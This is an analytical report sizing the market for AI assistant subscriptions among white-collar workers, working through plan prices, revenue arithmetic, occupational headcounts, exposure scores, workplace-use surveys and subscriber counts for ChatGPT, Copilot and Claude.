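# How large the market for AI assistant subscriptions among white-collar workers could be

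## What is being sold, and how the revenue is calculated

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product, built on a language model, that a worker instructs in ordinary language. It can draft a letter, summarise a contract or clean up a spreadsheet, and newer versions carry out multi-step tasks. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft. All four companies offer some version at no extra charge and sell fuller versions by monthly subscription.

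Much of the demand at work comes from white-collar workers, also called knowledge workers. These are managers, professionals, technicians and office staff, who mainly handle information. The potential revenue from them and their employers depends on how many of these workers there are, how many use AI, how many of those users have a paid plan, and how much the seller receives for each paid user. Some sellers charge extra for heavy use.

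### Personal subscriptions and employers' seats

A worker can come to have a paid assistant in two ways: by buying one, or by working for an employer who does.

A personal subscription is a plan that an individual pays for, whether for work, private life or both. ChatGPT Plus is a typical example. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, it costs $20 a month and is billed only monthly. Students, pensioners and plumbers buy these plans too, and an accountant may use one to check tax rules or plan a holiday. Anyone estimating the white-collar market therefore has to decide how much of this money to include. The simplest rule is to include whatever white-collar workers pay, regardless of what they use the assistant for.

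A seat is one licence that an employer buys for one named worker. Employers pay partly for features that individuals have little need for: a single bill, control over access, spending limits and, in OpenAI's Business plan, a default rule against training models on the company's data. Smaller organisations can buy seats online. OpenAI sells two to 200 seats per subscription, and Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* gives a range of two to 150 for Claude. Larger employers move to an Enterprise plan.

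An employer can pay for a seat that nobody uses. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, removing a departing employee frees the seat for a colleague, but the employer keeps paying for it until the next billing cycle, which can be most of a year away with annual billing. Under the same rules, lack of use alone is not grounds for a refund. A seller's seat count is therefore good evidence of revenue but weaker evidence of how many people use the product.

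Microsoft's main AI assistant for businesses, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an add-on to office software that the employer already has. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert lists Copilot at $30 per user per month and Microsoft 365 E5, a high-end package of office and security software, at $60. Only the $30 is assistant revenue. Microsoft also includes Copilot Chat in its business subscriptions at no additional charge. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that, according to Microsoft, far more people use Copilot Chat than have paid Copilot seats. Those users add nothing to assistant revenue unless their employers upgrade them to the paid version.

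### What the plans cost

The table gives US list prices in late 2026, in dollars per user per month before tax. For OpenAI and Anthropic business seats, the lower figure is the price with annual billing, and the figure in brackets is the price with monthly billing.

| Seller | Personal plans | Premium personal plans | Business seats | Premium seats and bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Go $8; Plus $20 | Pro $100, $200 or $500 | Business Standard $20 ($25) | Business Premium $100 ($125) |
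| Anthropic | Pro $20 | Max $100; Ultra $200 | Team Standard $20 ($25) | Team Premium $100 ($125) |
| Google | AI Pro, about $20 | AI Ultra $200 | Included in Workspace office software | – |
| Microsoft | Included in consumer Microsoft 365 plans | – | Copilot Business $21; Microsoft 365 Copilot $30 | Microsoft 365 E7 bundle $99 |

Most of these figures come from the sellers, but the price of Claude Ultra comes from *Claude Pricing* (2026), a guide by the software vendor AI Toolbox. That price matches the one in Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, which listed the same tier under its older name, Max 20x. The Google prices come from PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans*, which reported in May 2026 that the top Ultra plan had fallen from $250 to $200.

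An ordinary plan now usually costs $20, whether an individual or an employer pays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge individuals about that much, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge employers the same for a standard seat billed annually. Microsoft's Copilot Business, for small and medium-sized firms, costs a dollar more. Microsoft did not change that price when it raised others in July 2026.

Above this level, customers are mostly paying for more usage. An OpenAI Premium seat costs five times as much as a Standard seat and allows five times the usage. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes the same ratio for individuals, with five times the Pro allowance for five times the price. Ultra has ten times Pro's weekly allowance for ten times the price. These buyers get almost no bulk discount. Google gives a larger one, since its top plan has a usage limit 20 times that of AI Pro at about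 ten times the price.

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists its most expensive plan at $500, which brings in as much revenue as 25 Plus subscriptions. A small number of heavy users can therefore add a good deal to total revenue.

Enterprise plans are harder to put in a table. OpenAI offers large customers custom prices and volume discounts, but its *Pricing* page gives no figures. Anthropic charges a seat fee for Enterprise access, which AI Toolbox puts at $20 a month, and bills all usage separately. Plans with the same $20 seat price can therefore differ in whether they include any usage.

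### The revenue identity

One line of arithmetic connects headcount, use, payment and price:

> yearly revenue = workers × share who use AI × share of users with a paid plan × revenue per user per month × 12, plus usage-based charges

Revenue per user is the amount a seller receives per paying user per month, after discounts. A usage-based charge is a fee that rises with the amount of computing or the number of tasks, and it may be added to a subscription or replace it. The equation is true by definition, so people who disagree about the total must disagree about at least one of the inputs.

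If half of 100 million workers use AI and half of those users have a paid plan, 25 million people, a quarter of the workers, are paying. At $20 a month, each pays $240 a year, and the sellers receive a total of $6 billion a year.

A paid share is usable only if its source specifies the group it refers to. In this example, 25 million people pay, which is 50% of users or 25% of workers. Applying the 50% to all 100 million workers would give revenue of $12 billion, twice the correct figure.

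Revenue per user is also an average across plans with very different prices. If one in twenty of the 25 million paying users moved from a $20 plan to a $100 plan, the average would rise to $24 and the yearly total to $7.2 billion. Errors also compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If four inputs are each 10% too high, the total is 46% too high.

The multiplication excludes usage-based charges because they don't necessarily rise with headcount. One worker may spend several times the price of his seat by running long automated tasks, while a colleague on the same plan never exceeds her allowance.

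The identity leaves out some of what AI companies earn. OpenAI bills software developers separately for its API, which lets them build its models into their own products. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), OpenAI also announced plans to test advertising in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT. A company's total revenue is therefore a poor measure of what it earns from assistant subscriptions.

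Companies and journalists often give revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing business, the run rate can be far higher than revenue over the past twelve months. If monthly revenue climbs in equal steps from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, the December run rate is $12 billion, but revenue for the year is $8.4 billion. Comparing one growing seller's run rate with another's yearly revenue therefore makes the first seller look too large relative to the second.

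### Addressable market, forecast and value

The addressable market is the yearly revenue if every customer who could use a product bought it at an assumed price. For the 100 million workers above, at $20 a month, it is $24 billion. This figure depends only on the assumed headcount and price, not on how many workers are likely to buy. Doubling the price to $40 a month doubles the addressable market to $48 billion, although in practice a higher price would put some customers off.

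Forecast revenue is what someone expects sellers to receive by a certain date. It depends on assumptions about adoption, how many users will pay, and discounts. In the example, it might be the $6 billion. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and actual results will eventually show whether they were. An estimate of the addressable market is much harder to prove wrong because it doesn't predict that sellers will earn that amount.

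An assistant's value to its users is separate from the seller's revenue. One of the two main ways economists measure that value is willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person or firm would still buy. A lawyer who would pay up to $50 a month for an assistant and gets it for $20 receives $30 of benefit that isn't counted in revenue. A clerk who would pay up to $15 does not buy at $20, so the seller gets nothing from him, even though he values the assistant and may well be using a free version.

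Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which someone would give up a thing they already have, and it is often higher than willingness to pay. The clerk might refuse to spend more than $15 on a month of ChatGPT and still want $50 to go a month without it. An economist can learn something from the $50 about how much he values the assistant, but a seller who charged that much would lose him as a customer.

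The total value to users can exceed the whole addressable market. If the 50 million users in the example valued their assistants at an average of $60 a month, the total would be $36 billion a year, compared with an addressable market of $24 billion and revenue of $6 billion. Competition affects how much of the gap between value and revenue sellers can close. A worker who would pay $60 has no reason to do so while a rival offers something similar for $20 or for free.

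### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Common errors in estimates of this kind are counting the same person twice, treating list prices as revenue, and multiplying a rich-country price by a worldwide headcount.

Double counting is easy because one worker can hold several plans. A person with a ChatGPT Pro subscription who joins an employer's Business workspace can keep both if she keeps her personal workspace separate, and OpenAI keeps charging for Pro until she cancels. Both payments count as revenue, but counting the two subscriptions as two people overstates the share of workers with a paid plan. Analysts can also count workers twice by sizing the personal and employer markets separately on the same headcount. For example, 100 million workers at $20 a month plus the same 100 million at $30 a month gives an addressable market of $60 billion a year, which assumes that every worker has two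 paid assistants.

Revenue can also overlap between companies. Foley notes that Copilot runs on models from OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic. Any money Microsoft pays those companies for the models comes out of its own sales, so adding all three companies' revenues can count that money twice.

List prices overstate what sellers receive, sometimes by a lot. Foley gives the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot as $30 "or less" because of recent discounting. Anthropic offers incentives to Enterprise customers who commit to a level of spending. Even a small firm gets a fifth off the monthly rate for a standard seat if it pays OpenAI or Anthropic by the year. The displayed price of Claude Pro, a personal plan, includes tax in some regions, and Anthropic doesn't keep that part.

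When an assistant is sold in a bundle, its revenue per user depends on how an analyst divides the bundle's discount. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) describes a package of Microsoft 365 E5, Copilot and tools for managing identities and AI agents. SAMexpert calculates that the parts cost $117 a month separately, so the discount is $18. An analyst who divides the discount in proportion to each part's price would credit Copilot with about $25 per user a month. One who thinks Microsoft gave the discount to get Copilot into more offices could subtract all $18 from Copilot's $30 price and credit it with $12. Over 10 million users, the difference is about $1.6 billion a year.

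Applying US prices to the whole world can cause a larger error than either of these. OpenAI first launched Go in India as a low-cost plan. It costs $8 a month in the United States, but OpenAI sets local prices for it in some markets. Suppose that 40 million of the 100 million workers live in rich countries, where subscribers pay $20 a month, and the other 60 million live in poorer countries, where subscribers pay $5. If a quarter of each group subscribes, annual revenue is $3.3 billion, a little over half of the original $6 billion. The total would be even lower if workers in poorer countries were less likely to subscribe.

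## How many white-collar workers there are

Statistical offices count workers by occupation, so the number of white-collar workers depends on which occupations you include. In the United States, that choice alone can move the total from 31 million to 88 million.

### Which occupations to include

Most countries report employment under ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Labour Organization (ILO)'s International Standard Classification of Occupations. Analysts usually count the first four of its ten major groups as white-collar: managers, professionals, technicians and associate professionals, and clerical support workers. The other six cover service and sales staff, farmers, craft workers, machine operators, labourers and the armed forces.

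The groups are based on skill and type of task, and many people in the first four rarely sit at a desk. Clerical support workers, who "record, organise, store, compute and retrieve information" in the definitions that WHO reproduces, clearly do white-collar work. But professionals include people who teach or who apply scientific knowledge with their hands. In a World Bank list of the more detailed groups, health professionals are in group 22, teachers in group 23 and health associate professionals in group 32, all within the first four major groups. Shop managers, in group 14, also fall within the first four, while the sales assistants they manage are in group 52 and do not.

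The United States uses its own system, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which has 23 major groups and divides occupations differently from ISCO. The SOC puts all sales jobs in one group, so shop assistants are counted with people who sell industrial equipment to factories. It also groups teaching assistants with professors, whereas ISCO classifies the assistants as personal care workers. American and international totals therefore never match exactly, even when an analyst tries to count the same people.

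### The count for the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million employees in May 2025. The table adds up the report's occupational groups under three definitions of white-collar work. The last column gives the addressable market if every worker had a $20 plan.

| Definition | Occupations | Workers | Share of US employees | Yearly revenue at $20 a month |
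|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Management; business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; science | 31 million | 20% | $7.4 billion |
| Middle | The narrow list plus office support; legal; arts and media; community and social service | 55 million | 36% | $13.3 billion |
| Broad | The middle list plus education; health practitioners and technicians; sales | 88 million | 56% | $21.1 billion |

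The figures for office support and sales are approximate because they come from applying the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2024 employment shares, 11.8% and 8.7%, to the 2025 total. The legal, arts and social-service groups together have roughly 6 million workers.

If white-collar work means mainly handling information, the middle definition fits best. The narrow one leaves out about 18 million office support staff, whose work is almost entirely handling information.

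The total depends most on whether it includes education, health and sales workers, who add about 32 million people, more than the whole narrow definition. They include 3.9 million retail salespeople, 3.4 million registered nurses (about twice the number of software developers), and about 1.4 million each of primary school teachers and teaching assistants.

Each of these groups is hard to classify. Nurses write many notes, but more than half work in general hospitals, where most of the job is at the bedside. Teachers plan lessons and mark essays between classes. The sales group is the most mixed, and an analyst could reasonably count the sales representatives but not the shop staff.

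The survey behind these figures covers only employees, so it leaves out people such as freelance translators and partners in unincorporated law firms, who are plausible buyers of a personal subscription. But it can count a person with two jobs twice, because employers supply the figures.

Household data give slightly different results. Data USA's *Office & Administrative Support Occupations* puts that group at 16.9 million in 2024, compared with about 18 million in the employer survey. Data USA's *Sales & Office Occupations* puts sales and office workers together at 30.7 million, which leaves 13.9 million in sales, close to the employer survey's 13.5 million. These differences are small compared with the effect of how white-collar work is defined.

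In the same household data, the number of office support workers fell 12.5% between 2014 and 2024, from 19.3 million. A ten-year forecast that holds the white-collar headcount constant leaves out changes like this one.

Sellers and investors, such as the venture capital firm Mayfield, tend to use larger numbers. Mayfield's *The $6 Trillion AI Teammate Economy is Here* (2025) classes 60% of US jobs, or 90 to 100 million, as white-collar. The percentage and the range are consistent, since 60% of the employees in the government survey is 93 million. But even the broad definition reaches only 88 million. To get to 90 million, Mayfield would have to include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, plus a few million more people, perhaps the self-employed. White-collar work could be defined that way, but the definition fits poorly with Mayfield's argument, which relies on spending of $105,000 to $135,000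 per employee. The average American wage is about $70,000, and the retail and teaching-assistant jobs needed to reach 90 million pay much less. Mayfield also converts its headcount into a $30 trillion global market, but that figure is total employment costs, not software spending.

### The world total

World figures are much less certain because detailed occupational data are missing for many countries. The World Economic Forum's *The Rise of Global Digital Jobs* (2024) used ILO occupation statistics representing 820 million workers, less than a quarter of the about 3.5 billion people who work worldwide. The 820 million includes every kind of occupation, not only white-collar ones. Within it, the Forum found 73 million people in jobs whose tasks could all be done from anywhere in the world. That test is far stricter than working with information, because it would exclude an accountant who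 visits one client a year.

A rough world estimate needs separate shares for rich and poorer countries. In the United States, the occupations that correspond to ISCO's first four groups make up nearly half of all employees, and a little more if insurance agents and similar sales staff are included. The table applies an assumed share of half to all high-income countries. Elsewhere the share must be much lower, because far more people farm, trade on the street or do manual work. The 15% to 20% used for those countries is an assumption, not an ILO count.

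| Countries | Workers | Assumed share in ISCO groups 1 to 4 | White-collar workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | about 600 million | 50% | 300 million |
| All others | about 2.9 billion | 15–20% | 435–580 million |
| World | about 3.5 billion | 21–25% | 735–880 million |

These totals include teachers and health workers. If the American proportions held everywhere, removing those two groups would leave 560 to 670 million people, and the narrow definition would give 310 to 370 million. The real figures may be lower, since teachers and nurses probably make up a larger share of the educated workforce in poor countries, which have fewer banks and software firms. Adding ISCO's sales workers to get a broader total makes little sense at world scale, because that group includes market stallholders and street sellers.

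Most of the uncertainty comes from the countries where prices are lowest. Each percentage point added to the white-collar share of workers outside rich countries adds 29 million people, nearly as many as the narrow count for the United States. The gap between the low and high estimates is 145 million workers. If all of them subscribed at $20 a month, revenue would be $35 billion a year, but at $5 a month it would be less than $9 billion. A 10% error in the count for rich countries could easily matter more to a seller than this gap.

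### The billion knowledge workers

Many presentations and market reports give the number of knowledge workers in the world as one billion. The figure comes from the research firm Gartner, where analyst Craig Roth wrote in a December 2019 blog post that the number had passed a billion that year.

Gartner (2021) loosely describes knowledge workers as people in "knowledge-intensive occupations, such as writers, accountants, or engineers". Nobody could reproduce a headcount from this definition, because it leaves unclear whether call-centre agents, nurses and bank clerks count, and the total depends on these cases.

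Other figures in the same press release give a rough idea of how broadly Gartner defined knowledge workers. Gartner forecast that by the end of 2021, 51% of knowledge workers would work remotely and remote workers would make up 32% of all employees. If every remote worker were a knowledge worker, knowledge workers would make up 63% of employees (32 divided by 51). The 2019 figures, 27% and 17%, also give 63%. This is an upper limit, since some remote workers may do other kinds of work. But remote work is mostly done at a computer, so the share under Gartner's definition is probably not far below 63%. A billion people would be 63% of about 1.6 billion employees.

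That is an even larger share than Mayfield's 60%, which was for one of the richest countries in the world. Under the ISCO definition, reaching a billion would require about 24% of workers outside high-income countries to have white-collar jobs. That is above the range assumed here, though not impossible.

The billion has since been cited without its context. Wonder's *Knowledge Worker Market Size*, a summary by a research service, attributes it to "a survey by Gartner", along with a figure of just over 100 million for the United States. It credits the 51% to the same survey, although Gartner had published that number as a forecast. A reader of the summary would reasonably assume that the billion came from an actual count.

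Gartner's competitor Forrester gives a similar figure, but it measures something else. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018* counts anyone who uses a smartphone, PC or tablet for work for at least an hour a day, which Forrester notes includes Uber drivers and cashiers. Its total rose from 478 million in 2012 to 865 million in 2016 and 1.25 billion in 2018. This growth reflects the spread of smartphones, since office employment can't have grown by 160% in six years. Forrester counts a driver who follows a map on his phone all day, but he has little reason to want an assistant that drafts contracts.

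### Office software as a second measure

Employers' spending on office software is a way to check the number of white-collar workers without relying on occupational categories. Someone whose employer pays for their email, documents and spreadsheets probably handles information at work, and the employer already has a software budget that sellers of AI assistants can target. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Microsoft 365 had reached 470 million paid seats. Organisations buy these seats, and only a small minority come with a paid Copilot licence.

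The figure is too high as a count of white-collar workers because it includes frontline staff. Microsoft sells cheaper plans for shop assistants, nurses and factory workers who need little more than email, chat and a shift schedule. According to AlphaSense's summary *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, paid commercial seats grew by 5%, led by small and medium-sized businesses and frontline workers. On a total of 470 million, that is about 22 million extra seats, many of which went to people not usually considered white-collar.

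The total is also too low because it leaves out people whose employers use other software, such as Google Workspace or the domestic office software common at Chinese firms. It also excludes people whose employers still run copies of Office they bought outright years ago, and the many freelancers on consumer plans.

These errors partly offset each other, and 470 million is at least consistent with a middle-definition world total of 560 to 670 million. The seat count is arguably the better starting point for estimating what employers might spend, because an employer that has never paid for an office worker's word processor is unlikely to pay $20 a month for an AI seat. At that price, 470 million seats would give an addressable market of about $113 billion a year, but only if employers paid as much for a cashier's AI assistant as for an analyst's.

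### Exposure to AI

Economists have tried to measure how much of each job AI could do. Much of this work builds on Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who divided occupations into tasks and rated how much of each task AI could complete to a high standard. They used five categories: none, less than half, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and all.

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, converts these ratings into a score for each occupation. He scores tasks in the lowest two categories at 0% and the others at 70%, 95% and 100%, then averages across all the tasks in the job. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and AI could do less than half of each of four tasks, 50% to 90% of each of another four, and 90% to 99% of each of the last two. The job's score is (4 × 70% + 2 × 95%)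 / 10, or 47%.

| US occupational group | Employees (millions) | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 18.3 | 75.5% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 | 68.4% |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 | 62.6% |
| Sales | 13.5 | 60.1% |
| Management | 11.1 | 49.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 | 40.7% |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.5 | 31.0% |
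| Education | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 9.8 | 23.1% |

The scores partly support leaving teachers and health workers out of the middle definition. There is less support for leaving out sales staff, who score higher than managers, although the average for the whole group does not show the difference between shop assistants and sales representatives.

Arnon classes a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and 42% of US jobs meet that threshold. Applying that share to 155.5 million employees gives about 65 million people, which is between the counts under the middle and broad definitions. The threshold does not measure whether those people would subscribe to an AI assistant.

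The scores depend heavily on how economists weight the ratings. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) used the same data and found that about 20% of the economy was exposed, half of Arnon's 40%. Acemoglu left out tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work and gave less weight to the next category up. Under his weights, the ten-task job scores 15% instead of 47%.

More importantly, people won't necessarily pay for AI to do every task it could do. Arnon assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks will eventually be automated, because automating the rest won't be both feasible and profitable. That lowers the affected share of current GDP from 40% to just under 10%.

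Very high exposure to AI could even reduce the number of seats. If software can do nearly all of a clerk's work, the employer may automate it and employ fewer clerks who need seats. Arnon found that employment in jobs AI could perform entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but he treats this as only suggestive, and such jobs are about 1% of the total.

Low exposure doesn't rule out demand either. If AI can do 40% of a weekly report, the task adds nothing to the exposure score, but the person who writes the report might still pay $20 a month for the help. Arnon's alternative calculation, which gives partial credit for such tasks, raises the exposed share of GDP from 40% to 48%. The ratings also predate assistants that can do long tasks on their own, so workers in some occupations near the bottom of the table may now have more use for AI than the scores suggest.

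## How many workers use AI, and how many have a paid plan

In surveys from 2026, the share of American workers who use AI in their jobs ranges from 28% to 50%, mostly because the surveys differ in how often someone must use it to count as a user. The number with a paid plan is harder to estimate, because many workers don't know what their employer buys, and sellers count subscriptions instead of workers.

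### How many people use AI at work

Gallup ran the largest of these surveys, asking 23,717 US employees in February 2026 how often they used AI in their role. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), half had used it in some form over a year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. In the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Pew's figure excludes workers who use AI only as a feature inside another program.

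The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked people about their AI use in a single week. They ran polls in March, July and October 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. People can't volunteer for the panel, so AI enthusiasts are less likely to be overrepresented.

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 adults in March, and half had used an AI service in the past week. Of the 719 users with jobs, 26% used AI mostly for work, 25% used it about equally for work and private purposes, and 46% used it mostly for "personal stuff". Some of this use was very light. Nearly half of the people who reported using Google Gemini had seen an AI-generated summary above their search results, and only 39% had opened Gemini itself and typed a question.

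The first two groups make up 51% of employed AI users but a much smaller share of all workers. In the July poll, 63% of the adults Ipsos screened had jobs. If the same share of the March sample had jobs, it contained about 1,280 workers, and the 373 who used AI at least as much for work as for private purposes were about 29% of them. That is almost the same as Gallup's figure for daily or weekly use.

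For the July poll, Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults and kept answers from 1,103 who had jobs. Epoch AI reports that 469 of these workers had used AI at least partly for work in the previous seven days, which is 43% before weighting.

| Survey (2026) | People asked | What counted as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February | 23,717 employees | Any use at work over a year | 50% |
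| Gallup, February | 23,717 employees | Daily or weekly use at work | 28% |
| Pew, February | Employed adults in a sample of 5,119 | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos, March | 2,021 adults | Past week, at least as much for work as for private purposes | about 29% |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos, July | 1,103 employed adults | Past week, at least partly for work | 43% |

The last two rows define work users differently, so they don't show that use grew from 29% to 43% in four months. A nurse who asked ChatGPT for ten recipes and for help with one email to her manager would have counted as a work user in July but not in March, when she would have chosen "mostly for personal stuff". If a little over half of the people who gave that answer in March had also used AI for work at least once, counting them would have made the March figure 43% too.

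Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the October poll, of 2,015 adults, as the first wave of a monthly series whose new wording may also affect comparisons with March and July. The October poll defines work as anything done to earn money, including freelance jobs. It has one overall question about who paid for the AI, while the July poll had a separate question for each service. A reliable trend will therefore have to start from October.

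These figures cover all workers, and white-collar workers almost certainly use AI more than the rest. July's 43% would be about 66 million of the 155.5 million US employees in the government's count. That is more than the 55 million in the middle definition of white-collar work, so at least 11 million users must be in other jobs, such as teaching, nursing and sales. Under the broad definition, which covers 88 million workers, the share who use AI is between 43%, if they use it at the same rate as other workers, and 75%, if no other workers use it.

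### Who pays, according to workers

In the March poll, Ipsos asked the 373 people who used AI for work whether their employer paid for or provided it. A third (33%) said yes, and another 11% had used both employer-provided and personal services. Half chose "my own personal subscription, or I used it without a subscription", and most of the rest weren't sure. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

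Half of them chose an answer that covers both people who pay $200 a month and people who pay nothing. The July questionnaire separated free plans from personal paid ones, and other answers from March also allow a rough split.

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for private purposes, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those with an employer's plan. Overall, the figure was 51%, which limits how many people could have been on each type of plan.

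Suppose that 15% of employed AI users paid for themselves. Then about 59% must have been on free plans and 26% on an employer's plan, because that is the only mix that gives the right average:

> 0.59 × 38% + 0.15 × 58% + 0.26 × 76% = 51%

Among work users alone, this gives about 44% on free plans, 17% paying for themselves and 39% with an employer's plan. The 15% is a guess. If it were 10%, the share of work users paying for themselves would be 11%, and if it were 20%, the share would be 23%. The free share would stay between 42% and 45%. The method ignores people with two kinds of plan, and each of the three percentages has sampling error. Even so, most of the people who gave the ambiguous answer were probably paying nothing.

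That leaves a little over half of Americans who use AI at work with a plan that they or their employer paid for. This share is self-reported in a poll, and there are good reasons to think the true share is lower.

The table shows the March answers for the main services, as a percentage of all 2,021 adults.

| Service | Used in the past week | Have a plan they pay for | Have a plan their employer or school pays for |
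|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| Google Gemini | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Grok | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The Copilot row must overstate the number of paid plans. Ten percent of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would be 27 million people with a paid Copilot plan from an employer or school, but Microsoft had sold only 15 million business seats worldwide by January. The question covered Copilot "incl. as part of Microsoft 365", so an office worker who sees a Copilot button in Word could honestly say yes even if the employer has never paid for a Copilot seat. Of those who reported having a Copilot subscription, 55% weren't sure how it was billed.

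If half of the work users who reported an employer's plan really had only the free Copilot Chat or something like it, the paid share of American work users would fall from 56% to about 37%.

Some answers about other services look doubtful too. A quarter of the people with a paid ChatGPT plan said they had Pro, which cost ten times as much as Plus. Many of them probably didn't know the name of their plan. 25 respondents reported a subscription to Clarity AI, which fewer than 0.5% of the sample had used in the past week. Only 44 people reported a subscription to Claude, so with errors of that size, the poll can't measure the paying customers of such a small service.

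### ChatGPT's subscribers

OpenAI said at a press briefing in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Business Insider report cited in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). About 8% of weekly users were therefore paying.

December's total of 100 million covers both personal subscriptions and business seats. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, or more than 59 million together. The total therefore grew by about 70% in nine months. Comparing it with February's consumer subscribers alone would overstate the growth as 100%.

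The same adjustment is possible for the summer of 2025. ChatGPT Plus and Pro had about 35 million subscribers in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). OpenAI also had 5 million paying business users in August, according to Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users*.

| Date | Weekly users | Personal subscriptions | Business seats | Total paying | Paying as a share of weekly users |
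|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 700 million | 35 million | 5 million | 40 million | 5.7% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | 9 million | 59 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | not given | not given | 100 million | 8.3% |

The paid share has risen even though the number of users grew by 500 million. The newest users of a free product are often the least committed, so that growth could have lowered the share.

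Part of the increase probably comes from the cheap Go plan. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that OpenAI expected the plan to help bring consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026. That forecast now looks too high, unless the actual total is well above the reported "more than 100 million". The total includes at least 9 million business seats, so personal subscriptions probably number around 90 million or fewer.

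Revenue depends heavily on the mix of plans. Business seats rose by about 4 million in the six months to February, and at the same pace there would be about 15 million in December. That would leave 85 million of the 100 million as personal subscriptions. At US prices, these would bring in $20.4 billion a year if they were all Plus and $8.2 billion if they were all Go. OpenAI has not said how many subscribers have each plan, or whether the 100 million includes education accounts.

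The 8% is also imprecise, because a subscriber who doesn't open ChatGPT for a week still counts as paying but not as a weekly user. The user total may also cover products other than ChatGPT. CTV News reported that when OpenAI announced in August that it had passed a billion active users, it was counting users of all its AI products, including the programming tool Codex.

The 8% figure is a worldwide average, and Americans seem to pay much more often. In the March poll, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 4% paid for their own ChatGPT plan, or about one payer for every eight users. Worldwide, there was one personal subscription for every 18 users at about the same time. Scaled up to the adult population, the poll gives about 84 million American users and 11 million personal subscriptions. The United States therefore had less than a tenth of ChatGPT's users but about a fifth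 of its personal subscribers.

The poll and OpenAI's count agree reasonably well on personal subscriptions but less well on business seats. The 3% of American adults who said their employer or school paid for ChatGPT would be about 8 million people, while OpenAI had just over 9 million paying business users worldwide. School accounts probably explain some of the mismatch, and rounding could explain some more, since 2.5% would be fewer than 7 million people.

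### Copilot, Claude and Gemini

Microsoft first published a seat count for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2026. Foley calculated that the 15 million paid seats were 3.3% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial subscribers. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million seats by late July. That is 6.4% of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats Microsoft reported in October, or 6.7% of January's 450 million, so the choice of date makes little difference.

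Microsoft added more than twice as many Copilot seats between April and June as in the previous three months. If it added about 15 million over the two quarters, more than 10 million came in the second. A few very large employers can noticeably change the total by themselves. One of them, England's National Health Service, is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

Microsoft gave no new seat count in October, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. This growth does not establish that Microsoft had 45 million seats by then, because daily use can rise either when employers buy more seats or when people who already have seats start opening Copilot every day. Microsoft also said in July that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, which suggests that existing users were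 using it more.

The 6.4% is low partly because the 470 million seats include frontline staff. If frontline staff held a third of those seats and none of them had Copilot, nearly 10% of the remaining office workers would have it. The one-third figure is only an illustration, and the NHS contract shows that some Copilot seats do go to people who spend little of the day at a desk.

Anthropic reports its business in terms of customers and revenue. Its October 2026 application to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) adds that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000 and that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month. Neither figure can be converted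 into a number of seats. A customer spending more than $100,000 might have a thousand office workers using Claude, or might have built Claude into its own product and have no seats.

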